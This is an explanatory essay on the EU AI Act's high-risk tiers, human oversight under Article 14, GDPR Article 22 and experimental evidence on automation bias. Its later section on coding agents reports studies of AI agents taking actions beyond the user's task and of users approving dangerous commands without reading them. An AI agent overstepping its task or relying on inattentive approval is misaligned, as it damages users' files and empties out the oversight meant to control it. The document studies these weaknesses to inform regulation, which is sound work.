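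The draft is unclear about how far this goes. One paragraph keeps the exemption for parts that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the decision. Another appears to deny it to any component of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the second paragraph would make a harmless calendar tool high-risk as soon as a vendor connected it to a recruitment agent.

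General-purpose assistants are harder to classify under a law based on intended purposes, because a provider may not state a particular purpose. The European Commission proposes to treat an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter pasting CVs into the chat window. Applied strictly, the proposal would cover any chatbot that its provider sells for every kind of office work.

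Most developers will presumably respond by writing better exclusions. An employer that still uses the assistant to rank applicants would then take on the provider's duties. The developer would normally have to help by supplying documentation, information about known failures and technical access, but under the amended Article 25 it owes no such help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A careful exclusion therefore frees the developer from both the provider's duties and the duty to help, and leaves the provider's duties with an employer that may have no means of testing the model.

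### The CV-screening tool from start to finish

The vendor in the call-centre example must first determine whether its product is an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, so a fixed, hand-written rule, such as rejecting everyone without a driving licence, probably does not qualify. The vendor's tool does qualify, because it has learned from past applications which CVs resemble those of successful employees.

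The vendor then turns to the employment entries in Annex III, which cover systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates. One of the Commission's examples is nearly the same product, a system that compares CVs with job descriptions or earlier hiring data and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can overrule it, but they use its rankings as a primary input, and the Commission classifies it as high-risk. The filter does not exempt such a system, because scoring candidates is more than a procedural or preparatory task. Predicting from a CV how well somebody will do a job is also profiling, which alone would rule out an exemption.

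If the vendor removes the ranking, the product only extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database that recruiters can search. The draft lists this version as exempt. It describes the task as "narrow procedural" but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, a mistake that the final version will presumably correct.

The exemption is hard to apply when a recruiter searches the database. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission classifies as high-risk a tool that takes criteria such as years of experience, searches an agency's CV databases and other sites, and returns a shortlist of matching candidates. A recruiter who types "five years of customer service, speaks Polish" into the exempt database also gets a list of matching candidates. The difference may be that the sourcing tool weighs the candidates, while the database only retrieves what the recruiter asked for. An exact keyword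 search would then be exempt, but sorting the results by "relevance" would not. Many search tools would also count "call handling" as customer service, and it is hard to say whether that is weighing or retrieving. Even a plain database can do harm if it misreads foreign degrees, because applicants who hold them will never come up in a search.

If the vendor keeps the ranking, a new product will have to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027.

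Article 9 requires the vendor to run a risk-management process throughout the product's life. The vendor must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate their probability and severity under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. For this tool, the risks would include rejecting people because of career breaks. A foreseeable misuse would be a recruiter reading only the first ten names.

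Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the vendor must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. For example, it might test the tool on the CVs of 1,000 men and 500 women with similar qualifications. If the tool shortlists 200 of the men (20%) and 60 of the women (12%), a woman's chance is three-fifths of a man's. American regulators have long used four-fifths as a rough warning line in hiring cases. The AI Act has no such figure, so the vendor would have to decide what gap it could defend.

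To test for ethnic bias, the vendor needs to know the ethnicity of the people in its data, but data protection law usually makes this difficult. Article 4a, added in July 2026, allows providers to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

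The vendor must also write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the tool complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The tool must automatically log events so that people can later trace how a problem arose. A log showing only that the tool ran on 3 March would be of little use in investigating an applicant's rejection, so it helps to record the model version and the score too.

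Accuracy is the most awkward requirement because it is not obvious what counts as a correct answer. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, and the vendor must state the level and the metrics in its instructions. If the vendor measures agreement with recruiters' past choices, the tool can score well by repeating their prejudices. If it measures how well people later did the job, it has no data on how the applicants the employer did not hire would have performed. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the vendor, subject to harmonised standards, most of which are still missing. Article 14 also requires the vendor to build the tool so that a person can oversee it.

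### Tiers set by training compute

The Act sorts general-purpose models differently. A model belongs to the upper group, those with "systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Engineers often estimate this figure by allowing six operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for every token, or fragment of text, in the training data:

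training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The compute threshold applies regardless of a model's purpose. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the 10^25 threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

A model that reaches the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses none. The Commission can reject that argument, and can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

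A developer can estimate compute before the training run ends and cannot change it by describing the model differently, but it is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, for instance by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models over time. It also catches large models that do nothing alarming. The Commission may adjust the threshold to keep up, but it would still be judging models by the computation used to train them rather than by what they can do.

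A compute threshold can't identify the CV-screening tool as sensitive, since even a very small model can rank applicants badly. A list of uses doesn't cover a powerful model until somebody gives it a purpose, so it makes sense to have both. In doubtful cases, the developer of a model above the threshold has to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception, while the vendor of a CV database decides for itself whether its product is an exception and files an entry.

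### Do the lists pick the right systems?

One complaint about Annex III is that it reflects political bargaining more than evidence. The list covers risk assessment for life and health insurance but not for car or home insurance. It also appears to leave out tools that private landlords use to rate would-be tenants for reliability, unless the rating amounts to a credit score, although losing a flat can be as serious as losing a job. The Commission gives sensible reasons for including recruitment, namely that hiring is the main way into the labour market and that employers know far more than applicants do. But these reasons concern power and importance, and they include no figures on how often such tools cause harm.

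Measuring each system's risk would probably work worse than listing high-risk uses. A new product has no record of accidents, so the estimate would have to come from the provider, who benefits if it is low. An outsider can more easily check whether a tool ranks job applicants than whether its expected harm exceeds some number. Science alone also can't determine how to weigh a lost job against a delayed benefit payment, and it is reasonable for elected legislators to decide. These are good reasons to use lists, but they don't justify giving tenants less protection than borrowers.

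The lists also suit harms that happen to one identifiable person at a time. Suppose a companion chatbot has five million users and a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to serious depression in each of them. That would mean about 5,000 cases, and the chatbot would pose more risk, as the Act defines it, than most hiring tools. Yet companionship is not a listed use. Other rules may apply, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, and the duties of the underlying model's developer, but none of them would require the chatbot's provider to carry out the full risk-management process required of the seller of a CV-ranking tool.

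The draft guidelines contain a smaller example of the same problem. The Commission notes that the wording of a job advertisement can strongly influence who succeeds, and that drafting it from biased data can increase discrimination. It still exempts software that turns a recruiter's chosen tasks and qualifications into a job description. Each description may do very little harm, but thousands of employers could be using the same software with the same slightly off-putting style.

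Some people distrust the filter because the company that decides whether it applies also saves money by using it. But without some filter, software that schedules interviews or acknowledges applications would carry the same duties as software that ranks people, and the rule on profiling already keeps the most worrying products in the tier. A vendor that uses the filter must also explain its reasons in writing. If a market surveillance authority finds that the explanation was wrong, it can order the vendor to comply with the duties, and it can fine the vendor for misclassifying the system to avoid them.

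This modest duty to document and register applies to systems that fall under Annex III and then use the filter. A vendor can avoid it by deciding that its product was never a recruitment tool. Careless or dishonest companies will find this easier, and an authority will learn of such a product only through complaints, its own searches or questions from a customer.

The Commission can amend the lists, which is the usual answer to gaps in them. It must review Annex III every year, and it can add, change or remove uses by a delegated act. This is a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can change the conditions of the filter in the same way. Using a delegated act is much quicker than adding a ban to Article 5.

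To add a use, the Commission must show that the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It must consider, among other things, reports of past harm, how many people the system could affect, whether they can opt out, and whether the damage is reversible. Evidence therefore has a more definite role in amending the list than it had when the list was first negotiated. To remove a use, the Commission must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

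The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. Tenant screening could plausibly go under essential private services. A companion chatbot fits none of the eight, so adding it would require a new law. The same page gives December 2027 as the date when Article 7 begins to apply to Annex III. If that is right, the Commission can't add tenant screening before then unless legislators amend the Act again.

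## Human control in law: what must a person be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Lawyers and engineers also speak of a "human in the loop", a "human on the loop" and "meaningful human control". They often use these terms interchangeably, but an arrangement that fits one may not fit another.

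### What the terms mean

Suppose the call-centre company's CV-screening tool proposes to reject 400 applicants. In one set-up, no rejection goes out until a recruiter clicks "confirm". In another, the tool sends each rejection at midnight unless the recruiter has taken that name off the list. The recruiter may see the same screen either way, but if she is ill that day, all 400 rejections go out under the second set-up and none under the first.

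*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this difference. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by itself but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. A well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) puts approval at level five and a limited time to veto at level six, as successive steps towards autonomy. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, because doing nothing blocks the decision at level five but lets it through at level six.

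People on the loop can have very different amounts of control. A recruiter who checks the list before midnight can save an individual applicant, while one who reads the logs every Friday can only change how the tool treats later applicants. Baum and Laux also count people who set limits in advance and can revise them as on the loop. Their example is a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct, although a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity.

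Neither position guarantees that the person does any good. Baum and Laux therefore define a human overseer more strictly, as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A recruiter who confirms all 400 rejections without reading them is in the loop but isn't an overseer. Baum and Laux concede that how much reduction counts as substantial is difficult to say.

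Meaningful human control is a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If an employer has decided that time spent caring for a relative should not count against applicants, a hiring tool meets this condition only if its rankings follow that decision. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

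Neither condition requires anyone to watch individual decisions. The emergency brake could meet both even if no driver ever touched it. But a recruiter who reads every file on her screen may have little control if the tool has already left out the best candidates.

### Article 14, ability by ability

The AI Act's term is "human oversight", which it explains mostly through what an overseer must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system so that overseers can exercise them "as appropriate and proportionate".

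An overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter using a screening tool should know, for example, that it often misreads foreign degrees, but she doesn't need to know how its model works internally. She also needs to know what is normal in order to notice an anomaly. If a third of the people on a typical shortlist are over 45, she would only notice a shortlist with nobody over 45 if the tool showed her such totals.

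The provider must also enable the recruiter to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as overtrust. The Act mentions it particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as a CV-screening tool. This provision requires only awareness, and a recruiter can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. A provider could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual, although it would do more by, for example, hiding the score until the recruiter has written down her own view. Experiments are needed to show whether either measure works.

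The person must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the tool gives an applicant a score of 82. The recruiter may take this as an 82% chance of doing the job well, when it measures how closely the CV resembles those of past employees. Under Article 14, correct interpretation takes account of "the interpretation tools and methods available". If no reliable method exists for explaining a model's individual outputs, a provider can argue that it doesn't have to supply one.

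The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal matters for the tool with the midnight deadline, because the recruiter may discover a mistake only after the rejection has gone out. She can correct it only if she has a way to reopen the application and the job is still open.

Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. This is easy for recruitment software, since a day's pause harms hardly anyone. A system that controls the pressure in a gas network needs a planned fallback, because simply switching it off could be more dangerous than the original fault.

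These are all requirements for the product. The provider can build the measures in or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter reread one rejection in twenty. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This flexibility is sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and water supply, but it lets providers argue that a particular ability would be disproportionate for their product.

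### The person the employer assigns

Article 26 requires the employer to choose competent overseers and support them, but it does not specify a caseload or time per file. It also leaves the employer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The provider may therefore supply a tool with every control that Article 14 requires, and the employer may still assign a trainee to review 400 files in half an hour.

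According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compliance teams prepare for this duty by pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever overruled the system or had time to.

Some deployers will have to describe their oversight measures in writing before they first use a system, as part of a fundamental rights impact assessment. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 27, which requires this of public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most of the listed uses, and of deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority. An ordinary private employer with a CV-screening tool doesn't have to do this assessment, so an inspector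 may have to reconstruct its oversight arrangements afterwards.

The assigned person will often be the recruiter who already uses the tool. Baum and Laux see this as a difficulty, because people who are part of a process can lose the distance needed to criticise it. They distinguish between people who form their own judgment alongside a system and people who see the case through it. A judge who considers a risk score together with the rest of the case can in principle reach the same view without the score, while a surgeon whose view of the tissue includes the machine's labels can't. A recruiter who reads the original CVs is like the judge, but if she reads only the tool's summaries, with the "relevant" skills highlighted, she is closer to the surgeon and can hardly notice what the tool left out.

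Baum and Laux suggest two remedies. The employer can have someone other than the recruiter look at patterns across many decisions, and the vendor can design the tool to show where the recruiter's judgment disagrees with an independent benchmark. Both cost money, and a small employer may have only one recruiter.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

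The value of this rule depends on the word "separately". Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If one checker always copies the other, the rate stays at one in ten. It also stays well above one in a hundred if both make the same mistake because the photograph is poor. Recital 73 allows one of the two to be the person operating the system and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. However, such entries would show only that two people clicked to confirm the match, which doesn't establish that they judged it separately.

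The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A shopping centre that uses face recognition to spot banned visitors would not be exempt, assuming data protection law allowed the system at all. The exemption can therefore cover settings where a mistaken match may lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. The obvious justification is speed, since border guards may have only seconds, but that argument is much weaker for a detective studying old footage.

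The two-person rule also complicates Baum and Laux's argument that oversight is by nature corrective, so an overseer, as such, is never necessary to the decision. The rule appears in an article headed "Human oversight", yet it makes two people necessary to the decision. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's terms, and they accept that one person can both oversee a decision and be necessary to it. Their distinction is still useful for describing a system, but the legal term "human oversight" evidently covers some required approvals as well as powers to intervene.

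### Human involvement as a boundary: Article 22 of the GDPR

Under Articles 14 and 26, human control is a duty that comes with a permitted system. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement instead determines whether the rule applies at all. People have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give recruitment without human intervention and automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples.

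A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. These rights already apply, while the AI Act's duties for CV-screening tools start in December 2027.

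If the decision is not "solely" automated, the company doesn't need one of the three grounds and the person doesn't have these particular rights. This gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. A lender with 10,000 applications a month would need 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time employees, to review each one properly for 15 minutes. A ten-second glance at each would take about 28 hours. If both count as human involvement, the lender can avoid Article 22 with roughly one-ninetieth of the staff time that real reviews would take. Article 14 gives companies no such incentive, because the duty still applies when the reviewer is nominal, and an ineffective overseer is evidence of a breach.

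The 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities reject token involvement and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. This is the right reading of Article 22, but it is hard to enforce because applicants receive only a letter with a name on it and can't see what the lender knows, which is how many seconds its reviewers spend on each file.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems avoid this weakness because a promise that a person will make the final decision doesn't remove a system from the tier. However, one of the conditions of the Article 6(3) filter does involve human review.

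### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA sells banks scores that predict whether people will repay. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms and treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend.

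The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to make or refuse a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to explain a score it didn't understand, and SCHUFA, which did understand it, would have no such duty under Article 22.

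After this ruling, a company can't rely on a person at the end of the process if an earlier automated step has effectively settled the result. The reasoning plausibly extends to CV screening. If recruiters interview only the top ten names, the ranking has already settled the result for the applicant in 200th place. Baum and Laux are more cautious about rankings and recommendations in general. They treat the legal meaning of "decision" as a separate question that their causal definitions can clarify but not answer.

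"Strongly" is also hard to measure. A recruiter who agrees with the tool in 98 cases out of 100 may be copying it, or the tool may be good at obvious cases. An employer could test this by giving her some files without the ranking and checking whether she reaches the same results. The ruling doesn't require such a test, and a company that suspects its reviewers add nothing has little reason to run one.

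### The attempt to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a companion bill to its AI amendments. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention becoming a formality.

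If companies can't openly automate a decision, some will automate it anyway and employ a nominal reviewer, and the applicant then loses the right to contest the result. The change might serve that applicant better by allowing open automation with a real appeal. But applicants can appeal only after they are refused, and they have to know about the appeal and ask for it. If 400 people are rejected and five appeal, the employer needs a person to review only those five cases, and the other 395 get no human review. EDRi's concern is therefore well founded unless companies make appeals very easy to use.

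The change may not survive in any case. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it appeared to be gone from a Council draft by March. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes several GDPR amendments in the position the Council agreed on 21 October but mentions none to Article 22, which is only indirect evidence for EDRi's account. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. For now, Article 22 keeps its original wording.

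### Human involvement as a limit on a ban

A person's involvement can also make an otherwise forbidden practice legal, so more is at stake than with the similar boundary in Article 22.

The ban on crime prediction has an exception for software that supports a human assessment. An officer's approval of the software's output is not enough, because the officer must already have evidence from another source.

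Article 26 sets a looser limit on facial recognition in recorded footage. As with live footage, police may not base an adverse decision solely on the system's output. But if an officer looks at the match and agrees with it, the decision might no longer count as based "solely" on the output, even if the match is still the only evidence. The two-person rule would make this harder, but national law may have waived it for the police. Requiring independent evidence, as the crime-prediction exception does, would protect suspects better.

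### Three reviewers

The definitions give different results for three reviewers whom the call-centre company might appoint.

| Reviewer | In or on the loop? | Oversight under Articles 14 and 26? | "Solely" automated under Article 22? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves each file in ten seconds | In the loop | Probably inadequate | Probably yes |
| Explains decisions but can't reverse them | Neither | No | Yes |
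| Can stop the tool but can't see why it acted | On the loop | Partly | Yes, if decisions take effect without approval |

The reviewer with ten seconds per file has to click before any rejection goes out, so she is in the loop however little she reads. Ten seconds may be enough to check whether an applicant has attached a required licence, but not to weigh a career break against long experience. If the vendor has done everything Article 14 requires, the failure is the employer's, because she lacks the support that Article 26 requires. The tracking condition probably fails as well, since a good explanation in a covering letter can't affect the result if nobody has time to read it.

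A reviewer who can't reverse anything isn't an overseer, because he has no authority, even if he is well trained and spends half an hour with each unhappy applicant. If the employer uses his reports to adjust the tool, he has some influence over future decisions, but that doesn't help the current applicant. A harder case is a reviewer who can approve with one click but needs a manager's written consent to reverse. He has formal authority, but an inspector would have to check how many reversals he requested and how many the manager granted.

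A reviewer who can stop a recruitment tool can deal with a failure that is visible from outside, such as the tool rejecting everyone overnight. She is much less useful if the tool shortlists women at three-fifths of the rate for men, because each rejection looks ordinary by itself. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a system that uses another company's general-purpose model to help read CVs and score applicants. They found that the system's vendor may lack technical information it needs from the model's developer, and the employer may then struggle to oversee the system.

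She doesn't necessarily need a reason for every score. Doctors use blood tests without knowing the chemistry, if they know how often the tests are wrong and for which patients. If the vendor gives her tested error rates for different groups of applicants, she may understand the tool's limitations well enough to satisfy Article 14. She would still have trouble with Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of those decisions. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy because the person who understands the system can be an engineer at the vendor.

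Even if a person oversees the tool well, Article 22 still applies if the tool's rejections take effect without anyone approving them. The employer must then either have a person genuinely decide each case or rely on one of the article's exceptions. If the exception is contract or consent, the employer must also let rejected applicants take their case to someone who can change the result. A stop button alone does not satisfy either requirement.

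## Do human overseers catch errors? The evidence

The case for human oversight depends on the overseer being able to notice when the system is wrong, having the time, information and authority to act, and reversing wrong outputs more often than right ones. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require companies to create the conditions for this. Researchers have tested whether doctors, recruiters, bankers and programmers do catch a system's errors.

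### Noticing the error

According to the standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a recruiter never looks at a strong applicant whom the tool ranked 200th. In a commission error, the person follows a system's wrong output, as when a recruiter invites an unsuitable applicant because the tool ranked him first.

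In an influential 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked several hundred online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants who also saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, although they could have copied it, and they were poor at judging how accurate the algorithm or they themselves had been. The scores also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. Judges might do better than online workers, but the experiment gave little evidence that people can easily tell a good score from a bad one.

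In a later medical trial, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. They read each scan twice, at least two weeks apart and in random order, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. They still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings with the AI, and in 132 of these (45.5%) the clinician had read the same scan correctly without the AI but followed its wrong diagnosis when it was shown. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites this figure as an example of how Article 14 anticipates automation bias but cannot prevent it.

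The figure makes the trial sound worse for human oversight than it was. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings. The published breakdown implies that clinicians got 77% of those readings right when working alone, and still got 67% right when they saw the AI's wrong diagnosis.

Warnings did not solve the problem. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when the confidence displayed with each scan was low. Even so, wrong diagnoses misled clinicians most often in a range where the stated confidence was only 25%. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. This is discouraging for Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, because the clinicians knew the AI made mistakes but believed the mistakes did not affect them.

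Experience helped clinicians resist the AI's errors. After reading a scan correctly on their own, ligament specialists switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis an average of 1.6 times each, compared with 4.5 times for clinicians from outside the specialty. But the non-specialists also gained most from the AI, with their accuracy rising from 79.0% to 95.5%. Likewise, a junior recruiter assigned to a screening tool may make better decisions than she would alone, but catch fewer of the tool's errors than an experienced recruiter would.

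Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. In a 2005 visual search experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters algorithmic recommendations of varying quality as they reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs for a software engineering job. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately. Improving a tool may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

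### Time and information

The largest body of data on approvals comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on a user's computer. Many ask the user for approval before running a command, dozens or hundreds of times a day. They are not usually high-risk systems under the AI Act, but they show what happens when a company relies on repeated approval.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared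 early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful on their own computers. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But neither point easily explains why the testers got so much worse during the session.

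Users do push back on Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them. This may be because a plan describes the intended work in ordinary language and comes up much less often than a request to run a command. Some of these rejections will reflect taste rather than a mistake in the plan, but they suggest that users are reading the plans.

An AI agent's request to run a command can be hard to judge even for a user who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 (some of them the same reports), the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains.

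The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that supervision varied with risk, trust and time pressure. It warned designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may only show that they are tired.

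Asking users for permission less often did not help them catch overreach in one experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules beforehand about what an agent could always do, could never do or had to ask about. Users of this design saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond their task, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that the agents carried out, users had approved 133. Of the 140 rules, 114 only told the agent to ask, so users still had to decide while they were in the middle of something else.

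Human reviewers of exam marks or job applications are similarly short of time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. This left under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

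### The arithmetic of overriding

An overseer who catches many errors can still make the results worse by reversing decisions that were right. For yes-or-no decisions, let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors the reviewer misses, and the second covers those the reviewer creates. The illustrative numbers below assume 1,000 cases and a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors (d) and reverses 3% of correct outputs (f).

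| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 60 | 12 |
| Right outputs the reviewer reverses | 27 | about 29 |
| Errors after review | 87 | about 41 |

The same reviewer helps in one case and doubles the number of errors in the other. In both cases she is more than 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one, so the third premise is too weak if it only compares rates. She helps only if she reverses a larger *number* of wrong outputs than right ones, which happens when e is greater than f/(d + f), or about 7% for this reviewer. If she reversed right and wrong outputs at the same rate, she would help only with an AI that was wrong more than half the time.

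In the knee trial, the AI was wrong in about 91 of every 1,000 readings, and clinicians corrected 61 of those errors. They changed only about 6 of the AI's 909 correct readings to wrong ones, which left 36 errors. By this measure, the clinicians were good overseers despite their automation bias. At those rates, their review would reduce errors as long as the AI's error rate stayed above about 1%. In practice, clinicians would probably correct a smaller share of a better system's errors, since people notice rare errors less and may try less hard when the system is better.

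The formula counts every error equally, but some errors often do more harm than others. Refusing a harmless command may delay a programmer by one minute, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a week's work, so review can be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors. In hiring, employers and applicants may weigh the same errors differently. An employer that wrongly invites someone to an interview loses an hour. It may hardly notice a good applicant it wrongly rejected, but that applicant has lost the chance of a job. The formula also doesn't fit scores or rankings well, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

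In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the human was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This is roughly what one would expect, because a weaker reviewer has few errors to correct in a strong AI's work and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

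Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer from these results in *Humanwashing* that better models may lead to worse outcomes, but the meta-analysis doesn't establish that. Suppose a new model raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 95%, and the combined accuracy of the AI and its reviewer from 82% to 92%. The reviewer used to add two percentage points and now subtracts three, but together they make fewer errors than before. The finding is a reason to question what the reviewer contributes, but it doesn't justify keeping the older model.

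### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. In the experiment, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train recommendation systems. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while a "fair" version left both out.

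In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the same two countries then chose one applicant from each of 12 successive pairs. Some received advice from the fair AI, some from the generic AI, and some from neither. They earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

The researchers told the professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Professionals without any AI favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians.

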